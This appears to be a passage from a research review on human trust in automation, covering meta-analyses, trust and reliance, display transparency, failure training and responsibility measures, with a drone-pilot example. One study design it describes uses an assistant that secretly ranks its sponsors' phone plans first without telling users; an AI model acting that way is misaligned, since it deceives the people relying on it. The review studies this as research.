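Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) collected 29 studies of trust in robots for *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. Only 10 had usable correlations and 11 had usable experimental comparisons. The average correlation between trust and the factors in those studies was 0.26, and the average experimental effect was 0.71. Almost every study measured trust by asking people about it once, after they had dealt with the robot.

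Hancock and colleagues grouped the factors by whether they concerned the robot, the person or the environment, which included the task and the team. They divided the robot's features into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as appearance and personality. Five years later, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) extended the analysis from robots to automation generally, using comparisons from 30 studies and correlations from 16.

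| Factors | Robots, 2011 (*r*) | Robots, 2011 (*d*) | Automation, 2016 (*r*) | Automation, 2016 (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The machine | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Its performance | 0.34 | 0.71 | Not given | Not given |
| Its attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 | Not given | Not given |
| The environment | 0.11 | 0.47 | Too few studies | Too few studies |
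| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

Hancock and colleagues concluded that a robot's performance and attributes were the main drivers of trust, ahead of the environment and personal traits. Their figures support this for performance but much less for attributes. Of all the groups of factors, attributes had the weakest correlation with trust, and in experiments they only equalled the environment. The experimental figure for performance came from only two studies, though their results were close, at 0.71 and 0.74.

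The evidence that personal traits didn't matter was weaker still. It also came from two experiments, with effects of 0.01 and −0.88. Hancock and colleagues warned that they might have found no effect because there were too few studies, and the 2016 analysis supported this. With more studies, the experimental effect of personal factors rose to 0.49, almost as large as that of machine factors. Machine factors still correlated much more strongly with trust than personal factors did.

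*Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) updated the robot analysis and identified several more factors that significantly affected trust, with some in each category. The early conclusion that trust depended mostly on the machine therefore partly reflected what researchers had chosen to study.

In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) sorted 21 studies by how the user was vulnerable. Most definitions of trust include vulnerability, but few experiments isolate it. In some of the studies, the user depended on a robot of uncertain competence. In others, the robot asked for personal information, played a game for money, or was large, heavy and close by. After the researchers removed four outliers, the changes that experimenters made to robots or their circumstances raised trust by an average of 0.33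 standard deviations.

The effect was largest, at 0.49, when users depended on a robot of uncertain competence. It was 0.26 for personal information, 0.26 for money and 0.13 for large robots. Only the first differed significantly from zero, and McKenna and colleagues concluded that designers should concentrate on performance. However, the four effects did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.53), so the true effects behind the estimates of 0.49 and 0.26 may well be the same size.

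The experiments in the first category often didn't vary the robot's competence either. One compared a robot with a tablet computer, and another a robot that made neutral comments with one that made vulnerable ones. These experiments show that changes in a robot's form or manner can raise trust when people are unsure how good it is. If the robot is no better at its job, some of that extra trust may be overtrust.

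The effects behind these averages also varied widely between studies. With the outliers included, McKenna and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.74 to 1.45. A manufacturer therefore couldn't use the average to predict how a friendlier voice would affect trust in its own drone.

### Trust ratings and what operators do

People's trust ratings closely match what they say they would do. In the experiment with imaginary AI systems, McGrath and colleagues also asked participants whether they intended to follow each system's recommendations. Their final statistical models explained over 70% of the variation in those intentions, and trust was the only significant predictor. But participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting, about the same short story, and nobody had to act on their intentions.

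The link between trust and reliance is far weaker when researchers observe behaviour. Patton reviewed studies that both asked people about their trust and recorded whether they used automation or followed its advice. She reports a weighted average correlation of 0.15, so trust explained about 2% of the variation in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

Both extremes come from experiments with the simulated dairy. Muir and Moray found the correlation of 0.71 in a comparison with only six operators. With so few people, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.24 to 0.97. John Lee and Moray found the correlation of −0.23 in one of their comparisons, which had 18 operators.

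The average is uncertain too. Patton's table lists 25 correlations from ten papers, but half of the participants come from one paper by Chien and colleagues. Three of that paper's entries cover 120 people each and the other two cover 360 each, so the table may count the same 360 people three times. Without that paper, the average weighted by sample size falls to about 0.10. Another paper reported a significant correlation between trust and one kind of reliance but gave no figure for a second kind, where the correlation was not significant. This omission may have raised the average. The relationship would still be weak after any of these corrections. Ranes and colleagues found the same gap between attitude and behaviour in Army aviators.

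Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Greater reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised reliance. For example, if better landing software increased pilots' trust by 10 points out of 100, their use of it might increase by about 5. A company that judged the upgrade by trust ratings alone would therefore overestimate how much more pilots would use the software.

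Many researchers nonetheless treat reliance as a measure of trust. Patton names several papers that do so and argues that this leads to false conclusions. She also questions how much attention calibrated trust deserves if trust has so little influence on reliance. She thinks trust still affects how operators experience their work, because someone who has to depend on a machine they distrust is likely to feel more stress and may neglect other tasks to watch it.

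Her doubt about calibration goes a little too far, since badly mistaken trust can still cause harm. To learn whether a pilot relies on a drone at the right times, researchers should record when he takes over and how the drone was performing, as well as ask him whether he trusts it.

### Trust and checking

Patton also pooled studies of monitoring. As in the simulated dairy, people who trusted the automation more tended to watch it less (average correlation −0.31). This correlation is stronger than the one between trust and reliance, and she suggests that eye movements may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

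The evidence is thin, though. The average combines three correlations from two papers, one with 35 drivers and the other with six operators. Patton left out a fourth correlation because the people in that study had to click for extra information instead of glancing at a display. Including it shrinks the average to −0.14.

Later work supports a link between trust and attention but suggests that it depends on the type of trust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) pooled three experiments with separate ratings of trust in the automation's performance, process (how it worked) and purpose (what it was for). People who had more trust in its performance looked at the automated task less often, but trust in its process or purpose had no such association. A pilot who trusts a drone's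 designers, for example, may still want to check whether it is drifting.

Operators may also look away because they are busy. In one study that Patton describes, people spent less time looking at the automated task as their workload rose, although their trust had not changed. In another, they looked at it less even as their trust fell. A drone company that tracked its pilots' eyes could therefore mistake an overloaded pilot who needs help for one who trusts the automation.

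### Why the correlation may understate trust

Trust can help explain how reliability affects behaviour even if it predicts little about how one person differs from another. Statisticians say that trust *mediates* an effect when a change in trust produces part of the effect. Suppose extra false alarms reduce the share of warnings that pilots respond to by 20 percentage points. If a statistical model attributes 8 of those points to a fall in trust, trust mediates part of the effect.

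Chancey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, found this pattern among 88 people who flew a simulated aircraft while responding to an alarm. The alarm was right 60% or 90% of the time and prone to either false alarms or misses. Trust mediated the effect of the false-alarm rate on compliance. Patton cites two other papers in which trust mediated the effect of reliability on behaviour.

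These results partly meet the standard that Lewis and colleagues proposed, because trust can mediate the effect of false alarms only if people's trust ratings help predict their compliance after controlling for the false-alarm rate. But the experimenters randomized the alarms and not people's trust, so people's estimates of the false-alarm rate might have influenced both their ratings and their responses. In that case, trust would only appear to be a cause.

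Imprecise measurement can also weaken a correlation. A pilot who decides five times whether to use an aid gives only a rough indication of how he usually behaves. Psychologists estimate the effect of this imprecision with a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of the ratings × consistency of the behaviour measure)

If the true correlation is 0.30 and the two consistencies are 0.9 and 0.4, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.18. Mixing questionnaires that measure different kinds of trust may lower the average correlation further. The true correlation is therefore probably stronger than Patton's 0.15, though she could not say by how much because studies seldom report enough detail.

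The most important limitation of her correlations is that they compare different people, while a supervisor often wants to know what happens when one person's trust changes. A correlation across people can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each person, as in this invented example of three pilots before and after a software upgrade.

| Pilot | Trust before | Flights left to the software, before | Trust after | Flights left to the software, after |
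|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70% | 50 | 80% |
| B | 60 | 60% | 70 | 70% |
| C | 80 | 50% | 90 | 60% |

Each pilot relies on the software more when he trusts it more. Yet at both times, the most trusting pilot relies on it least, and the correlation between trust and reliance across pilots is −1. Pilot C may tend to give high ratings, or he may be a better pilot than the others and need the software less.

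To separate these patterns, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. Jian's scale has twelve statements, too many for a pilot to answer in the middle of a flight, so McGrath and colleagues tested a version with three. In two further studies, the short version detected differences in a system's trustworthiness and predicted intentions much as the full scale did. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to autonomy*, found that as people used an alarm repeatedly, their trust in it rose and their attention to it declined. That fits the link between trust and checking, but boredom or practice could also make people look less.

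### What the averages leave out

Pooled studies can only compare causes of trust that earlier researchers examined. When Hancock and colleagues searched for studies in 2011, their terms included competency, predictability, failure rate and personality, but not responsibility or certification. They did not estimate the effect of predictability separately, so the analysis can't show whether operators would prefer a machine that makes fewer errors or one whose errors they can foresee.

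The analysis by McKenna and colleagues contains only indirect evidence about responsibility, in the sense of serving the operator's interests. The closest evidence comes from games in which a robot could treat people fairly or unfairly with money. The average effect on trust in these games was 0.26, with a standard error of 0.14, which is too uncertain to count as a clear finding. Some of the experiments also changed something other than fairness, such as whether the other player looked like a robot or a human.

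For a second study, McGrath and colleagues designed a more direct test, writing versions of the phone-plan story in which the assistant either ranked plans by quality or put its sponsors' plans first without telling the user. With enough experiments of this kind that end in real decisions, researchers could compare the effect of whose interests a machine serves with the effect of its competence.

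None of the 12 statements on Jian's scale concerns who would be legally responsible for an accident. Surveys have asked people about manufacturers and regulators, but those opinions are not ratings of a machine. The pooled studies include no estimate of the average effect of telling an operator that an authorised body has approved a system, so they provide no basis for ranking certification above or below a good record of performance.

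## Usability experiments on displays, explanations and training

Manufacturers can change what appears on the screen and employers can change what operators learn before they start work, whereas an operator's personality is hard to change. To find out whether such a change calibrates trust, an experimenter has to measure separately how often people accept the system's advice when it is right and how often they overrule it when it is wrong. If the first figure rises while the second falls, people may simply have become more willing to agree. Many experiments on displays and training record only one of these figures, or only ratings of trust.

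### What the operator needs to see

A drone pilot whose landing software is right only 60% of the time in fog would benefit from a screen that showed the drone's state (fog is blurring the camera), its intention (it will lower the parcel onto the patio), its confidence (60%) and its limits (it has had few tests in fog). He could use the intention to see what he would be allowing, the confidence to decide whether to look for himself, and the limits to judge when to doubt the confidence figure.

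Much of the research on display transparency follows a model that Chen and her colleagues proposed in 2014. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the model's three levels. The first covers the system's current state, goals and plans. The second covers its reasoning and the constraints it has considered. The third covers the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are. Researchers call a display more transparent if it includes more of these levels.

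The timing of a warning matters as much as its content. Suppose the pilot, who is watching nine other drones, needs eight seconds to notice a warning, study the picture and press "stop". A warning 15 seconds before the drop leaves him seven seconds to spare, but the same warning five seconds before the drop comes too late, however accurate it is.

A screen can be easy to use without helping the operator judge whether the system is right. Researchers often measure usability by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I think that I would like to use the Recommender frequently". A drone's landing screen with one large green button might score well, but it would make approving a bad landing as easy as approving a good one. If the pilot takes the easy-to-use screen as a sign of good software, he will trust the drone more even though it is no more competent.

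In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's condition, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Accurate information from either display helped, but inaccurate information made pilots do worse than those with no aid, especially when the display gave commands. A pilot who is told what to do doesn't have to work out the right response, and so may miss a mistake he might otherwise have noticed.

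### Confidence displays

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 flight instructors each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the network's overall reliability. The other half also saw a continually updated display of the network's confidence in its own ability.

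The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the network's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. This is good evidence of calibration because the pilots both judged the aid better and flew better.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), the pilots commonly reported a crude method, which was to reject all low-confidence advice even though some of it was right. This avoided some misuse of the automation but led to some disuse. Whether the method is worthwhile depends on how often low-confidence advice is right and how well the pilot does without it.

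Tatasciore and colleagues ran an experiment that allows this calculation. On each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, it also labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". These students had learned in training that the labels meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right, and the experimenters made sure the software's accuracy matched those figures.

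The table gives the number of correct choices in 100 missions. The last column is calculated from the students' average rates of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

| Label | Missions | Correct if they always accepted | Correct if they always rejected | Correct in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 50 | 45 | 5 | About 44 |
| Somewhat confident | 50 | 30 | 20 | About 41 |

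The students used the labels, accepting more of the highly confident advice and taking longer over the rest. But their total of about 85 was not significantly higher than the 84 of students who saw no labels. They would have done slightly better by accepting all the highly confident advice. Checking the other half of the advice helped them considerably, and the pilots' rule of rejecting all low-confidence advice would have been the worst policy there.

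The labels also had little chance to help in this experiment. During practice without the software, these students chose correctly 82% of the time. If they had accepted all the highly confident advice and made the other choices by themselves, they would have been right about 86% of the time, only two percentage points more than the students without labels. A confidence display should help more when the system's accuracy varies more widely, or when the operator does badly alone. It also has to be accurate, unlike the scores in Gor and colleagues' quiz tournaments, which helped little when humans and AI disagreed.

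### Showing the reasoning

A more transparent display lets operators check a system's advice. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked people to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with the help of a software planner. For each mission, the planner offered a first-choice and a second-choice plan. People completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The least transparent display gave basic information about the plans, the next added the planner's reasoning, and the last added its predictions and their uncertainty.

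The planner's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions. Performance, trust and usability ratings all rose with transparency, while workload and response times did not. People with the fullest display were best at both following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, so they relied on the planner more accurately as well as more often.

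Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface and showed uncertainty separately from the other predictions. People again performed best with the fullest display, and the improvement was clearest in their rejection of wrong advice. This time, though, they took longer to respond.

Tatasciore and colleagues found a more one-sided benefit. Each student completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a fuller one that graphed how the software had scored each vehicle. If the software had overlooked heavy rain, for example, the symbol for rain would be missing from the graph. These are the results for students who saw no confidence labels.

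| Measure | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (out of 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust (out of 5) | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 57 | 61 |

At these rates, the students would have made nearly five more correct choices in every 100, almost all by accepting correct advice. The fuller display reduced disuse but left misuse about the same, even though the screen showed the evidence of each mistake.

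Trust also rose with the fuller display, though the software was right 75% of the time with either display. Some of that increase was justified, since the students did better. But a designer who looked only at the trust and usability scores would think the display had solved the whole problem. Such a display might do much less good on a task where wrong advice is common or dangerous.

People got better at rejecting wrong advice in Mercado's experiment but not in this one, perhaps because the mistakes were of different kinds. Mercado's participants had a report that the planner hadn't taken into account, and could compare it with the planner's stated reasons. The students had to find an error in a set of sums within 25 seconds.

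Adding detail to an explanation can also remove its benefit. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes two experiments by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy while software suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw both the reason and how old the information was ("Dense fog ahead, 1 hour").

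In the first experiment, giving people only the reason made them less complacent and improved their choice of route, without adding to their workload. People who were also given the age of the report did about as badly as those given no reason. Both of these groups reported more trust in the software than the group given only the reason, so choosing a display by trust ratings would have meant choosing one of the worse ones.

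The researchers suggest that the extra words were ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog has had time to clear or that it is well established. If so, the remedy is to write clearer messages rather than to give less information. But in their second experiment, when people had information about both routes, the reasons brought no clear benefit and seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

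### Explanations for people who can't check them

Military operators can compare a plan with a map. Someone who uses an AI system to examine a mole usually has no such check, and depends on what the system's makers disclose. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested several ways of introducing a skin-cancer system to 418 people in Britain. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

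Each person judged the system's predictions on 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture appeared next to a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. People rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and those with the best estimates earned a bonus.

The researchers gave each participant one of five introductions to the system. One had no examples, one had two confident predictions, one had two unconfident predictions, and one had one of each. The last also had one of each, but demonstrated the system's limitations by showing that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction.

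Examples alone made little difference, whether they were flattering or not. Demonstrating the system's limitations had an inconsistent effect compared with the introduction that had no examples. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the system's performance. The two groups differed significantly in calibration on three measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. On a longer questionnaire about the system as a whole, the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's general tendency to trust and other background factors.

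The set of 15 pictures people happened to see seemed to matter far more than the introduction. It accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely trust matched performance, while the introduction added about 3%. The researchers conclude that experience of the system mattered more than anything people heard beforehand.

Part of that 31% may come from how calibration is calculated. Suppose the system is right on 70% of the pictures in one set and 90% in another. People who rate it 70 out of 100 on every picture will look perfectly calibrated on the first set and 20 points off on the second, even if they noticed no difference between the sets. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings, which is a better guide to how much people responded to what they saw. The researchers found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 pictures, but their attempt to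 model it picture by picture failed.

The participants also rated trust, trustworthiness and accuracy almost identically, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93, and they never had to decide whether to see a doctor. The experiment therefore does not show whether people who know that a blurred photograph can cause the system to make a mistake would take a sharper one, or ignore a reassuring result.

Researchers have begun to ask similar questions about language models. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, cite a 2025 study which found that how an AI system marked the factuality of its answers could affect users' trust, and a 2024 study which found that expressions of uncertainty could change how much people relied on a system. A change in reliance is an improvement only if people rely less on the wrong answers in particular.

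In one experiment, 157 people planned a course timetable with a human adviser. When the adviser made a mistake, people trusted the adviser less, but seeing an AI assistant catch the mistake did not make them trust the assistant more. The participants received advice and did not operate the AI, so the result may not apply to a drone pilot. It suggests that displaying a system's successes won't always increase trust, even when more trust would be justified.

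### Warnings before the first drive

In some of the driving studies that Jieun Lee reviews, people who heard about a car's limitations trusted it less at first. In 2019, German researchers reported two simulator experiments that tested whether a warning could protect trust later, when something went wrong. The car drove and overtook by itself on a motorway while the driver played a game on a tablet. Some of the cars malfunctioned, slowed down and stopped safely at the roadside.

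In the first experiment, drivers had practised with such a stop but did not know what might cause it. In the second, some drivers practised with a stop and learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors. Others learned only that the car had a safe mode. The table shows average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, among drivers whose cars malfunctioned.

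| What drivers knew | Before the malfunction | Just after | At the next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had practised a stop, no causes given (first experiment) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Knew only that a safe mode existed (second) | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Knew the causes and had practised a stop (second) | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

Trust fell and soon recovered in the first two groups and barely changed in the third. Practice alone didn't prevent the fall in the first experiment, so knowing the cause may have kept trust steady in the third group. The groups were small, with 11 and 12 drivers in the second experiment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

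The warning did not significantly lower trust before the drive either. That is convenient for manufacturers, but it doesn't show what drivers learned from the warning. A driver who knows that white lorries confuse the sensors should trust the car less beside a white lorry and as much as before on an empty road. The researchers showed that a warning can keep trust steady, but they measured trust in the car generally, so they could not tell whether anyone made this distinction.

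Introductions can also raise or lower trust directly. Körber and colleagues found in 2018 that what drivers were told about an automated car's trustworthiness affected how much they trusted it when they later used it. Drivers can therefore have different levels of trust in the same car depending on whether the introduction was favorable or cautionary, and at most one of those levels can be right. To improve calibration, an introduction would have to cover where the car does well and where it does badly, because general praise or caution shifts trust in every situation.

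### Practising with failures

Operators who are told that a system can fail may still not look for failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared telling people that a system can fail with letting them find out for themselves. They recruited 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, but had to exclude one. An automatic aid sounded an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair.

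The experimenters warned all participants that the aid might fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid caught all ten faults for one group but missed two of the ten for the other. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled most of them correctly, but it missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Fault | Only warned | Warned and had experienced misses |
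|---|---|---|
| Tenth (no alarm) | 80% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Thirteenth (no alarm) | 22% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Fourteenth (false diagnosis) | About three-quarters followed it | About three-quarters followed it |

The first time the alarm failed, participants who had experienced failures in training did far better than those who had only been warned about them. By the second failure, the groups were about equal, because the warned group had learned from one real failure what the other group had learned in training. The training let participants encounter their first failure where it could do no harm. This is valuable for drone pilots, whose first surprise might otherwise be a collision.

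The benefit did not extend to the false diagnosis. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for faults that set off no alarm. People seem to learn about the particular function that failed, so their trust has what Lee and See call high functional specificity. A course for drone pilots would therefore have to include a missed aircraft, a false report that the ground is clear and a bad choice of route, since practice with one may not prepare pilots for the others.

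Of the students who followed the false diagnosis, one in five had looked at all the information they needed to see that it was wrong, so checking more did not guarantee that they would spot the error. Checking also took effort. Students who had experienced misses called up about 19 pieces of information a minute while all seemed well, compared with 14 in the other group.

These results partly conflict with a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in novices or experts. The review uses "automation bias" to mean both overlooking problems that an aid misses and following an aid's wrong advice. Bahner and colleagues' training reduced errors of the first kind from 80% to 18%, so the review's conclusion is too strong if it means that training never helps. The false diagnosis result is consistent with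 that conclusion. The students took the test in the same session as the training, with failures still fresh in their minds, so the benefit might fade.

### Reading time, clutter and persuasive mistakes

Information added to a screen takes time to read. In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, people classified targets more accurately when they could see how accurate and uncertain the sensors were, but they decided more slowly and had a higher workload. Other experiments have not found these drawbacks, and students in Tatasciore's experiment decided faster with the fuller display. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 controlled experiments on the subject. Tatasciore's group cites it among the reviews finding that transparency can improve people's use of automation without slowing them down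 or increasing their workload. That finding is an average over particular displays and may not apply to a pilot with ten drones, who has less time to read than a student with one mission.

Designers can let operators choose when to see more detail. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this, with 73 and 88 students using software that was right 80% of the time. When students could choose, they used the fuller display on only 41% of missions, and about a fifth never used it. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they thought were hard, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

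Having the choice did not improve participants' use of the advice compared with a fixed display, and it increased their workload in the first experiment. The fixed fuller display also did not help them tell right advice from wrong this time, though the benefit remained when the researchers combined all their studies of this task.

Another option is to interrupt operators only when their reliance seems wrong. Okamura and Yamada tested several such cues in 2020, and people who received any of them had better calibrated trust than those who received none. A drone system could similarly alert a pilot who kept approving landings in fog, but it would need good estimates of both its own accuracy and the pilot's in fog.

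Explanations can also mislead operators by giving a convincing reason for a wrong answer. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased trust without reliably improving decisions, and warn that people may treat an explanation as an argument for the answer instead of using it to test the answer. Clearer or more fluent explanations could make this worse.

Designers can require people to commit to their own judgement before they see the system's. Ventura and colleagues cite work in which this reduced overreliance, even when explanations were available. The drone pilot would look at the picture and decide whether the patio was clear before seeing the software's conclusion. He could not do that for ten drones at once, so the software would have to select a few landings for him to check, and he would be relying on it to select the right ones.

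## Who is responsible when the system fails

When software chooses which few landings a drone pilot should check, it will sometimes choose wrongly. Suppose it leaves out a dangerous landing, and the drone lowers a parcel onto a child the pilot never saw. The child's parents will ask who must answer for the injury, which is a question of law and ethics. The pilot may also wonder whether the company set up the software to protect bystanders or to save time. That question concerns responsibility in Muir's sense, the expectation that a machine will serve the interests of the people who rely on it.

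A company can design a system to act cautiously without taking responsibility when it fails, and the reverse is also possible. It might program its drones to abandon every doubtful landing, yet write contracts that hold pilots responsible for any accident. A pilot could sensibly trust those drones but distrust the company as an employer. Another company might promise to pay for all harm, yet set its software to favour punctuality because the payments cost less than the delays.

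### Trust in the people behind the machine

Surveys about driverless cars have asked about competence and integrity separately, both for manufacturers and for the cars themselves. Someone may accept that a company has the expertise to build a safe car but doubt that it is honest with the public. Americans who credited the technology with more integrity were more willing to adopt it, and messages that improved its perceived integrity increased that willingness. But the messages didn't make any car safer, so they may have produced some overtrust. The respondents were members of the general public, whose willingness to buy a car is only a rough guide to how a working operator would respond to a change in liability.

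Evidence from operators is thinner. *Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024) describes interviews with ten people in defence and security. One of them said of the chain of command, "I trust something because I'm told to." People in less senior positions tended to talk this way, while pilots and others who made their own decisions wanted to keep control and know what to do if the system failed. An operator who trusts a machine on orders is trusting the institution that issued it, so a procurement scandal could damage that trust even if nothing is wrong with the machine.

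Operators may also worry about being held accountable themselves. *Trust Me?* (McGarry, 2021) reports a workshop where 22 experts discussed operators who might find out in court that they were accountable for a part of the system they had known nothing about. This was opinion rather than measurement, but it suggests that an operator could think a system highly competent and still not want to supervise it.

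### Measuring the operator's share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes role responsibility from causal responsibility. Role responsibility is the set of duties an organisation assigns to an operator. Causal responsibility is how much the operator's actions affect the outcome. A drone company can give its pilot full role responsibility by contract, but the pilot's causal responsibility depends on what he can see and do.

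Their measure of causal responsibility uses entropy, written *H*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A choice that could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. For a system that recommends one of two actions, the formula is:

responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*)

Here *X* is the operator's action and *Y* is the system's recommendation. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the recommendation, and *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the uncertainty about the two together.

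Suppose the software recommends landing on 50 flights and turning back on another 50, and the pilot overrules it five times in each group. He lands half the time, so the uncertainty about his action, *H*(*X*), is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, we can predict his action with 90% confidence, and about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. His responsibility is the fraction that remains, 47%. If he overruled only one recommendation in a hundred, it would be 8%, and if he never did, it would be zero.

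A pilot who agrees with the software nine times out of ten has almost half the responsibility, because entropy rises steeply as soon as an action becomes slightly unpredictable. His score does not depend on whether he was right to overrule the software. A pilot who rolled a ten-sided die to decide when to overrule it would score the same 47%, while one who carefully checked every landing and agreed each time would score zero. The formula therefore measures how much a person's actions depart from what the system's output would predict, and is a poor measure of how much care he took.

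Douer and Meyer also assume that conditions stay the same and that the probabilities are known, and they leave out the time an operator has to act. The result is an average over many future decisions. It can help a designer compare two arrangements, but a court could not use it to divide the blame for one crash.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. The students saw each item as a rectangle and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be taller. A red or green light showed an aid's verdict on each item. Every student worked with a weak aid, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. For half the students, the rectangles were as hard to tell apart as they were for the weak aid, and for the other half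 they were as easy as for the strong one.

| Student's own ability | Aid | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt responsibility (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions assume that people use the aid as well as possible. Most predictions were fairly close, but weak students with a strong aid took on almost four times the predicted responsibility. They overestimated their own ability, and their extra involvement made the results worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light.

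In a second experiment, 30 weak students again took on far more responsibility with the strong aid than the model predicted (43% measured, 12% predicted). They also used an aid that was just as good at telling the items apart but was tuned to reject anything suspicious. It caught nearly all the defective items but rejected 65% of the good ones. With this aid, the model predicted that the students would take on 73% of the responsibility, and they took on 85%. A designer can therefore leave an operator with much more of the work by moving an alarm's threshold.

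How responsible students felt correlated with their measured responsibility at 0.94 across the six averages from both experiments. However, the feeling depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had actually contributed. The questions were also about contribution, such as whether students had relied more on the aid than on their own abilities, and nobody had to accept blame.

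The students also rated the statement that a human who uses the aid "remains responsible" for the process. Weak students with the strong aid gave it an average of 4.3 out of 7, but rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The questions are too different for a strict comparison, but people may well hold a human responsible for results even when that human contributed little to them.

### Whether accountability makes people check

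Operators who know they will have to justify their decisions may check the machine more carefully. Researchers have tested this mainly on commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction from an automated aid even though better information is available.

Following an automated aid's wrong instructions can be a very common error. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which students ran a simulated flight with an aid that gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right, but on average they still followed 3.9 of the six. They thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its reliability can't explain their errors.

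In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of this kind and missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to point out. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins cites their work as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that most accountability research concerns people dealing with other people.

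*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found a more limited benefit from accountability. In a simulated combat task, 52 students had to identify targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those the experimenters held accountable.

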